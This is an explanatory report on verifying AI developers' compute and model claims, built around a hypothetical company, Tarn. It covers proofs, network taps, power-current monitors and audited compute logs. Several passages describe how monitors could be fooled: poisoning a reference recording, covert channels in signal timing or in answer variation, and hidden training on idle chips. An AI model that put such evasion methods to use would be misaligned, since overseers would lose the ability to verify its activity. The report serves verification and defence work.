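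For Tarn-3, the statement might be, "I know a set of weights that matches this published hash, and on these questions it gets this score." To prove it, software turns the calculation into a long list of small equations that must all hold. It then encodes the list so that a single false equation corrupts almost every part of the encoding, and a few random checks are enough to detect it. This is a big advantage over rerunning segments, where the sample can easily miss a small lie.

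The proof takes a lot of computation because of the encoding. A GPU multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total in one quick operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving this operation, including the GPU's rounding, takes about 90 equations. A proof of training also has to cover more than a proof of inference, because at every step the program runs the model forward, works backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights.

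Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Proving a million such steps would take more than 28 years. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a large training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, Tarn's chips would need about 164,000 years to prove their 120 days of work.

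Older proof systems can prove only whole-number arithmetic, so engineers first convert the model to that form. The proof then covers a calculation similar, but not identical, to the one the GPUs performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the verifier wants to know what the chips actually did.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove a training run by proving only the finished model's test score. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations for a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proving time does not depend on how long the training lasted. This method would give Tarn another way to support subgoal 1.B without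 sealed hardware, although Tarn would see the questions and the auditor would have to know the model's architecture. It would not show what data Tarn used or how many operations the training took.

### A running count of training compute

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that the estimate of 500,000 reflects a poor choice of method. They propose a proof aimed at the kind of limit that Tarn has announced, a ceiling on operations. It would work as follows:

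1. Before training, Tarn publishes a hash that covers a private description of the training procedure, the dataset, the starting weights and the promised ceiling. Tarn hashes the dataset piece by piece and combines the hashes into one, so that it can later prove that a single example belongs to the set without showing the others.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. Tarn trains on them for one step and proves that this step followed the private description.
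3. During the run, the GPUs hash their intermediate results at every step, and Tarn publishes the hashes in a chain. Devices on the cables between machines make a separate record, without which Tarn could publish a consistent set of hashes for a calculation that never happened.
4. The auditor later names a step and some random entries in its results. Tarn reruns the step on its own GPUs and proves that the chosen entries match the published hashes and follow from correct arithmetic.
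5. Each proof carries a running total, equal to the previous total plus the operations in this step. If the total exceeds the ceiling, no valid proof exists.

Suppose Tarn-3 uses 2 × 10^20 operations per step and Tarn promised to use no more than 2 × 10^26 in total. Tarn reaches that limit at the millionth step and cannot produce a valid proof for any further step. The auditor never sees the architecture, although it could infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

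Most of the savings come from step 4, where the proof spot-checks the results of the training step instead of repeating it. The sampling formula applies here too. With 4,605 random entries, the auditor would miss an error affecting 1 percent of the entries about once in 10^20 times, and an error affecting 0.1 percent about once in 100. These figures apply to a single step, so the auditor must also challenge enough steps over the whole run.

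Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. On a $100 million run, that is $2–10 million. Most of the added cost comes from exact repetition. They expect a working prototype in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

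These are estimates for a system that does not exist, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge at a useful scale, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. Existing proofs cover small networks and light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on to a larger model, but they use the older whole-number arithmetic. The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every word. It leaves out models that activate only some of their weights at a time, reinforcement learning, and runs that span several data centres. According to the paper, the first two are increasingly important at the frontier. If Tarn-3 is a typical frontier model, the first working version would cover only part of its training, or none of it.

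### FlashProve

Proofs of inference are much further along than proofs of training. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* singled out proof of which model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful, and noted that Anthropic had promised a prototype. The company published one on 2 November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. A user could check whether a middleman had substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had tampered with the reply. Anthropic says such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

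Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider commits to the weights once per model, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A single H100 then proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds.

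Proving a response takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it, which is still a large improvement over earlier methods. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than normal inference. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. A provider could also prove only a sample of its replies. If Tarn's Finnish site proved one randomly chosen reply in 10,000, it would use about 1 percent more GPU time.

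The guarantee also depends on the software. Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs that the protocol is sound and reveals nothing about the weights. But Pogorelec reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match exactly, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

FlashProve proves inference, not training. Tarn could use it to show that a reply from Finland came from the model it had named, which is part of subgoal 1.A. The proof does not cover how Tarn made the model or what the Finnish chips did between replies.

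### What each method reveals, costs and assumes

For the Ohio run, Tarn's most practical option today is to let an auditor rerun parts of the transcript. No other method here can check large-scale training without excessive overhead, but it requires an outsider to handle Tarn's secrets, or at least guard the room that holds them. The two existing zero-knowledge methods avoid this, but they apply only to finished models.

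| Method | What it can establish | What Tarn reveals | Cost | What the verifier must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning random segments (Shavit) | The declared code and data lead to the declared weights | Hashes to everyone, and the full files inside a closed facility | 1.7% of the run's computing for 300 ten-minute segments, plus storage and any slowdown from exact repetition | The facility and its staff are honest, the sample is random, and forging a transcript is too expensive |
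| Zero-knowledge test of a finished model (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model gets a certain score | The architecture and the score | 131 seconds for the main operations at 13 billion weights | The cryptography is sound, and the test measures what matters |
| Zero-knowledge count of training compute (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | The sampled steps followed the committed procedure, and the total stayed under the ceiling | Hashes, the ceiling and the model's approximate size | An estimated 2–10% of training cost, after about three years of development | The open problems have solutions, and the record of network traffic is genuine |
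| FlashProve (Anthropic) | A reply came from the committed model | The reply, and nothing about the weights | 70–95 times the GPU time of each reply that Tarn proves | The cryptography is sound, and the code matches the checked design |

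## Can outside instruments confirm what a developer declares?

A rerun can show that Tarn's declared code and data produce Tarn-3's weights, but not what else the Ohio chips did in those four months. The chips' own counters can't prove this either, because Tarn's software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. An outsider therefore needs an instrument that Tarn doesn't control, such as a tap on the data cables or a meter on the power supply.

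Baker and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping the instrument separate from the AI chip. Owners can attach a separate device to chips they already have, whereas adding a feature inside the chip requires the chipmaker's help and takes years. The device can come from a supply chain that the verifier trusts. Its designers can also put security ahead of speed, unlike the designers of AI chips.

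Both sides still have to vet the device, since a device that watches Tarn's traffic could also be used to steal it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on a single design that is as simple as possible and open to anyone's inspection. Tarn could scan the devices, take a few apart and limit what they send out. The verifier could put them in enclosures that reveal tampering and regularly inspect a random sample.

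A device outside the chip has to infer what the chip did, so it is less precise. Baker and colleagues think that keeping the margin of error small may require a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less exact. In 2025 they judged that a cheat could probably get round both built-in and separate devices until engineers had solved a long list of problems.

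### Fingerprinting the traffic

Network taps copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges already use them. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange.

Taps on the cables between individual chips would reveal a great deal about a training job. But Baker and colleagues note that tapping all of this traffic would require redesigning proprietary hardware, some of it packaged with the chips. Encrypted traffic is also unreadable without the key. If Tarn switched on the sealed mode that encrypts the links between its GPUs, it would have to share the keys, which could weaken its security.

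*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. Everything that enters or leaves passes through a gateway, which hashes it. This is meant to keep the results of a secret job from leaving the building unnoticed. The gateway doesn't prevent the job itself, and it is useful only if guards, cameras or sensors can establish that data has no other way out.

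*A system overview* follows a single customer request through a similar design. At Tarn's Finnish site, it would go like this:

1. The customer's question comes in and the answer goes out. The tap hashes the data in both directions without interpreting it.
2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so Tarn and the verifier receive the same strings and each notes the time. Tarn keeps the original data, with a list of claims about it (for example, that certain hashes cover one customer's answer).
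3. At any later date, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. Tarn brings the matching data into a sealed room inside its own building.
4. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared job and test whether it was allowed.
5. The room releases a verdict and nothing else.

If Tarn can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate.

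The machines that check one another in this room form at least three small groups. Tarn trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the third, and no result leaves until all three agree. A verifier without fast AI chips can use ones it distrusts. It gives them the inputs but withholds the answer that Tarn declared, and a much simpler device, which the verifier trusts, compares the two answers. A corrupted chip can't fake a match because it has no access to the declared answer.

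The tap also has to be trustworthy. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and *A system overview* reports that they failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by using optical splitters. The simplest kind is made of strands of glass fibre fused together, so that light entering through one leaves through two. It contains no logic to corrupt, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

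In their design, the verifier computes the hashes on its own device. A splitter on the output gives Tarn a copy of everything the device sends, and Tarn recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is going out. A spy could also hide a message in the gaps in the signal, so the signal then passes through a device that Tarn controls, which evens out the timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that Tarn's device passed the hashes on unchanged.

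The gateway also overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message. Some of these parts need random numbers that neither side has chosen, so the two sides generate them with a cryptographic coin toss. Each side picks a number and commits to it with a hash. After both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If Tarn picked 0110 and the verifier picked 1010, the result would be 1100, though real numbers would be far longer. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

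Nobody had tested this design in hardware when the paper came out. Cankaya and colleagues had a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The largest gap they know of is in the model's own answers, because any variation between an answer and its rerun could carry information out. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would reduce the leakage towards zero.

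Ohio is a harder case than Finland because most of the traffic in a training run never leaves the building. *A system overview* says that monitoring training requires either a guarded boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its fastest internal links. Engineers at Amodo are still testing whether simple splitters work on links that fast.

### A supervisor beside each chip

In *Part II*, the technical volume of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Every AI chip would have a guarantee processor that monitors it and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. Because the checks would happen locally, Tarn's code and weights would stay private, and the only output would be a signed certificate.

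In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which could replace the existing network card. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the AI chip's internal workings. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to double-check one of the 192 computing blocks on a Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's work. One of their worked examples is a count of the operations in a training run across many chips, which Tarn needs for the ceiling it announced in Ohio.

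FlexHEG could also support promises about the future. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for a record of past work. If the enclosure instead permanently disables the chip when somebody breaks in, Tarn can promise that its chips will never run a job above the ceiling, and it can't back out without losing the chips. A rival worried about future models would care more about this promise than about a record of past training.

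The device is a long way from deployment. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade, but the prototype they cited in April 2025 only measured power. They estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to build the device into their AI chips, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers had started in April 2025, the new chips would have taken over around the end of 2028 at the earliest. An add-on for existing chips would be quicker to deploy, but an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily.

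### What the electricity meter leaves unexplained

A meter on the power cable is much simpler than either device. Every operation uses energy, so the electricity a chip draws ought to limit how much computing it can have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that this limit is very loose on its own.

The reason is that some operations use far more energy than others. On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, they measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on how precise the numbers were. Even for one common format, the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19. An honest developer could be anywhere in that range, so the verifier has to accept the highest figure, and a dishonest developer can use the difference. Hidden work then has to satisfy two limits:

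hidden operations ≤ unexplained energy ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

hidden operations ≤ what the chip can do in the time that declared work leaves free

The verifier's worst case comes when declared work takes up about 42 percent of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. With nothing hidden, that work could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts, a range of 143 watts. Uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't computing adds another 41 watts, for a total of 184. If each hidden operation used 0.51 picojoules, the lowest figure the three researchers assumed, 184 watts would power about 361 trillion operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's full rated capacity for the declared format. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip runs less precise arithmetic faster. This is an upper bound, and real jobs may not be able to reach it. In a practical test, the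 researchers concealed work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the permitted energy.

The bound tightens as the verifier learns more. It falls from 1.16 to 0.34 if the verifier reruns the declared work to measure its energy use and also knows the chip's clock speed and where the data sat in memory, but no method for observing those last two is ready to deploy. It falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also assume that the chip was already warm and that any hidden job resembles one of two realistic AI calculations. Kimpson and colleagues studied single chips and make no claim about whole data centres. If their best case did hold across Ohio, the unexplained capacity would equal 1,180 of Tarn's 20,000 chips. In 120 days, those 1,180 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 12 times the strict treaty threshold.

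How the current varies over time reveals more than the total. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on previously unseen models. Training stands out mainly when the chip updates the weights, because this step waits on memory and draws less current. When they disguised training in four ways, a strengthened detector caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a second test raised that figure to at least 98 percent.

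Kimpson, Baker and Graham applied a similar idea to whole sites in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their detector tracks the regular rhythm of training steps. It found training hidden among declared inference, but only in simulated power data.

### Recording the permitted work first

A detector that learns from examples of training may miss training disguised in a way the examples don't cover. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried recording the permitted work and flagging everything else.

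Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 GPU, in 62 runs over several days. The permitted work was a small language model, with 168 million weights, reading prompts and writing answers, plus idle time. Software split the recordings into five-second windows and computed 25 features for each. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted windows, and it scores each new window by how much it differs from permitted work. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in a separate recording of permitted work. In continuous use, a new window starts every second, and the alarm goes off when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

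The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On a day of recordings reserved for the final test, the monitor found all 188 episodes in which training shared the chip's time with permitted inference. Kimpson counts 47 of these as found because an alarm was already on when they began. The episodes lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

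These results are impressive for a probe clamped to a cable, but the false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks because the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during the half hour of serving, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, the 10,000 chips in Finland would set off more than 1,100 an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and ordinary non-AI computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time.

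The experiment also fits Tarn's Finnish site much better than its Ohio site. The declared work in Finland is inference, so training would stand out. Since Ohio's declared work is already training, the monitor there would have to tell Tarn-3 from some other model in training, which Kimpson did not try.

### How a bad recording goes unnoticed

If the recording leaves out a permitted job, the omission is obvious. Kimpson fitted one version of the detector to a recording with no idle time, and it raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the GPU was idle.

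A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the monitor raises no alarm. The threshold is set so that 5 percent of the windows in a recording score above it. Training windows score high, so if the operator trains a model during that recording and training makes up about 5 percent of it, the threshold rises into the range of scores that training produces. Kimpson added 18 training windows to 340 permitted ones, and the monitor then missed one hidden run completely. Training can also slip into the recording used to fit the monitor's model, which then treats training as normal. Permitted work sets off no more alarms than before in either case, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong.

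The verifier could test the monitor by running some training openly, but this may not expose the problem. With the 18 extra windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the hidden run, which looked more like permitted work. Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden work might. The recording should also cover several days, since a monitor using a recording from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of permitted work on other days.

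Most importantly, the verifier has to witness the recording and make sure that the operator cannot train during it. Kimpson compares this to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors may check a warhead against a reference warhead and the hard part is proving that the reference is genuine. If Tarn made the recording by itself and sent it to a rival, the absence of alarms would be almost worthless as evidence, because the rival would see no alarms whether Tarn had been honest or had trained a model while recording.

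### What Tarn could install alone

Tarn could install some of these instruments almost immediately, because power meters, current probes and basic network taps are sold commercially and Tarn needs nobody's permission to put them on its own cables. But a probe that Tarn owns is little better than the chip's own counters, because Tarn could alter the readings before passing them on. Gargiulo and Kulp assume that the auditor owns the probe, and they expect this to require access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

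An independent auditor could do this job for meters and probes, and could witness the reference recordings. But a foreign government would still want its own people on site, or at least people it had helped choose.

Cankaya and colleagues' gateway can't work as intended without a second party. The verifier relies on its own hash device and takes part in every coin toss, and the sealed room needs computers that the verifier trusts. If Tarn supplied all of these, it would control both sides of every toss. FlexHEG also needs outsiders, who have to be able to take sample devices apart. They also have to hold some of the keys that approve rule changes, because otherwise Tarn could raise its own ceiling whenever it liked.

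Baker and colleagues include voluntary commitments by companies among the pilot programmes that could bring such devices to maturity. Helping the devices mature is probably the best reason, for now, for Tarn to install them before any rival takes part. Engineers would learn how often the devices raise false alarms on thousands of chips doing real work, which they can't learn from an experiment on a single GPU.

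## What could a company log and publish on its own?

Tarn can keep accounts of how it allocates its chips on its own, whereas a probe or a tap needs an outsider on site before a rival has much reason to trust it. Tarn must already keep some accounts, because its managers have to decide which team gets which chips. In November 2026, Lifland proposed turning such accounts into regular audited reports, called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). A week later, Larsen and Dean described what a company would record, how it would turn the records into percentages and where it should publish them. A company could start on all of this without a treaty, a chipmaker's involvement or a rival's consent.

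Lifland intended the disclosures to support a different claim from Tarn's, that a company had slowed the improvement of its models by moving chips to other work. But an auditor can confirm how the chips were divided only after accounting for all of them, which subgoal 2.A also requires. Lifland argues that almost any promise about AI development needs this accounting, since a company could otherwise break the promise on unmonitored chips. For example, if Tarn promised not to use its newest model for research until some weeks after training, an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running the model early.

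### Every job in one database

Larsen and Dean want each company to build a database with an entry for every job on its chips. Each entry lists the job's size in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), the type of chip, the dates and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also list the code and datasets. In their example, a user called mchen uses 96,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips to run a program called train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9. That job would keep about 286 chips busy for two weeks.

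When chips are serving customers, the company logs which model is running, the number of tokens, and whether the exchange will be used in later training. It also keeps a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids storing their text.

When an AI agent launches an experiment, the log entries for the agent and the experiment link to each other. Without these links, an auditor would struggle to trace research that agents do. Claude was leading about 26 percent of AI research and development at Anthropic by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's own figures.

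The log would have an enormous number of entries, but developers already handle records on this scale. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its live monitoring had blocked about 0.002 percent of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and about 50 of those reach a human. An audit of Tarn's log would probably work similarly, with software checking nearly every entry and people reading very few.

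The company then converts all the hours into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, because an hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one. The choice of conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose Tarn spends 6,000 hours on new chips for research and 4,000 hours on H100s for customers. Research takes 79 percent of the total if Tarn counts one new chip as 2.5 H100s, but 75 percent if it counts one as 2, even though the actual usage is the same. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws that depend on compute thresholds. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that readers can at least redo the calculation.

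Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also helps safety, and they admit that the distinction is hard to make. Anthropic has already used AI to classify its own work for a different purpose. To produce the 26 percent figure, it collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records, had Claude study how staff did them, and had a separate Claude model grade how automated they were. If Tarn used such a classifier, an auditor would need to test it on jobs with known answers, because Tarn would have built it to classify its own work.

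Idle chips run no jobs to log, so the company has to estimate their share. Some are spares, some are broken, and some are in new racks not yet in use. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7 percent of compute is idle, which at Tarn would be 2,100 of its 30,000 chips. If those chips were secretly running jobs, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in two weeks, well over the strict treaty threshold of 10^24. A power meter would be more useful here than for declared work, because an idle chip should draw little electricity.

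### What readers would see

Larsen and Dean's example disclosure covers a company that is not slowing down. The company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for classifiers that monitor for misuse, and 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent is customer traffic that the company later uses for training. Larsen and Dean count this traffic towards capabilities, for a total of 66 percent. They define it as a subset of customer service, but the figures add up to 100 only if it is separate from the 19 percent.

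They compare it with a disclosure from a company that has slowed down. Capabilities work has fallen to 20 percent, serving customers has risen to 51 percent, and the misuse classifiers and other research have each risen to 11 percent. Such a company would give up future models for present sales, so it might recover part of the cost if it found enough customers.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a report every two weeks. Besides the percentages, each report would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. The sample would come from these projects because a company that wanted to look slow would hide capabilities work among them.

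The sampling formula for training segments also applies to these projects. If a tenth of the compute in the category belonged to capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one that was mislabelled. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. But someone would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from a description the company wrote.

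Lifland considers the public part desirable but not essential, since an auditor or a government could use the records privately. Tarn needs the public part more, because it aims to persuade people who will never see the database.

### Why the figures belong in a legal document

Tarn could post its percentages on a blog, but Larsen and Dean want companies to use a channel where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that developers publish under California's SB 53, and move as soon as possible to something with "real liability", such as financial disclosures or a report that regulators require by law.

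SB 53 is a weak start because it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a wrong percentage in a table might not count as one. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At that rate, the company spends $1 million about every 13 minutes.

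Lying in a financial filing is riskier, because a listed company that misleads investors about something important may have to face both the securities regulator and its own shareholders in court. Anthropic could use such filings. It had filed its registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and its shares now trade publicly, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors would also care about the figures, because chips earn money now when they serve customers but not when they do research.

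A company can also be held legally liable for claims that cryptography can't verify. A chip's signature covers one machine and a zero-knowledge proof covers one calculation, so neither could support the statement "We do no capabilities research on computers outside this log." But a chief executive can sign that statement, making the company answerable if it is false. Larsen and Dean recommend explicit statements of this kind about using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, the two evasions that worry them most. They also expect a signature to change behaviour inside the company, because a chief executive and board who might be held to the numbers would want to check them first.

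This threat works only if somebody can discover the lie and a court is willing to punish it. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that executives might still deceive the auditor, and that a group of employees might deceive the executives. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Karpf was criticizing the plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let outside evaluators monitor the company, but the objection applies equally to an auditor whom Tarn hires and can dismiss.

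Liability would therefore reassure some audiences much more than others. An American competitor is subject to the same courts as Tarn and has some idea of the penalties for a false filing. Beijing can't expect the same protection, and would be reassured only if it believed that American authorities would investigate and punish one of their country's leading AI companies for understating its activities to China.

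### An error of about 6 percent

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic scheme is good enough to verify a slowdown. A company with a real limit on its research would have strong reasons to cheat, and they think the logs, classification and ordinary audit would not be reliable if it did. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if the company tried hard to deceive them.

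The 6 percent figure is a forecast for a stronger audit system. It rests on an argument about possible attacks and defences, which is much weaker evidence than a record of audits at real companies. Larsen and Dean published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland has medium confidence in the broader case for VCAD.

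If such an error means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it could not hide the difference between the two example disclosures, where capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 percent. It would matter more when checking a tight cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A company that reported 15 percent might really be at 21 percent, 40 percent more than the cap allows.

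A six percent margin is far too wide for Tarn's purpose. Six percent of its chips is 1,800, and at 10^15 operations a second each, they would reach 10^24 operations in less than a week. An audited disclosure could show that Tarn had used most of its chips for customers without ruling out a training run that its rivals would consider dangerous.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic came closest to such a disclosure two months before Larsen and Dean published their plan. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. In the week of 13–20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic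 Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

These are the company's own estimates for a single week. Both are shares of research compute, so they do not alone show how the company divided its chips between research and customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, non-capabilities research is 4 percent of total compute but also comes to about 6 percent of research compute (4 parts in 68). The two categories may not match exactly, which would make two companies' disclosures hard to compare until the companies agreed on definitions.

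According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute is a poor measure of the effort that goes into it. The share can also overstate safety work, since a company could raise it by running a few compute-heavy experiments that taught it very little.

Anthropic said it planned to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this work has begun. With that access, an evaluator could check a compute log. But promising to let evaluators monitor some measures is a much weaker commitment than promising to publish an audited account of every GPU-hour each fortnight.

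Amodei's other voluntary steps in November limited timing. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the waiting period and supported Amodei's call for mandatory audits and embedded evaluators. But Lifland wants to cap research compute, while Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Outsiders would need something like VCAD to check the 14-day wait, because an auditor would have to find every internal job that used the new model and see when it ran.

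Companies have been more willing to publish single measurements. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a chart of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Anthropic published its own in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described Anthropic's chart as "responding in kind" and noted that labs rarely share such data. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the charts leave out an important part of how developers now train models.

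*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that companies should start by publishing the compute they used to train each model. They already have the number, because regulators require it, and could publish it the same day. Ritchie found no direct company figure for any of the leading models on a timeline of recent releases. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and half of all models have no estimate. Tarn has promised to stay under a ceiling on operations, so training compute is the most relevant number it could publish.

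Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations each, a statement that forum users discuss in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). One of them points out that the largest models could still have used more, and those are the models a rival would care about. SB 53 also begins to apply at 10^26 operations, so a developer that trained only smaller models would not have to publish a framework in which a false figure could be punished.

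Rivals can compare any disclosure with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how it estimates the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and for inference. If Tarn's published total were half of such an estimate, Tarn would need to explain the difference. If the two agreed, rivals would have slightly more reason to believe the total, but not the way Tarn divided it into categories.

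### What customers would pay for

Tarn may have reasons to adopt parts of this apparatus even if doing so never persuades a rival. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, lists several possible benefits of FlexHEG-type verification hardware. It could keep thieves from copying a model's weights, often a developer's most valuable software. It could detect sabotage by checking whether a training job matches what the developer specified. Customers could confirm that they were getting the model they had paid for, and chipmakers could sell more widely abroad if the hardware enforced conditions on use.

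IFP compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers could not tell how far a car had travelled, so they hesitated to buy. Once sellers could prove the mileage, trade improved. Aarne makes a similar case for data centres as a whole, arguing that customers would trust them more, developers could continuously prove to regulators that they were meeting security requirements, and deploying models abroad would be safer.

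Amodei also cites recruitment as a reason companies take an interest in responsible practices. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired chose it for some responsible practice, and other companies became interested in the practice after a few candidates turned them down and explained why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

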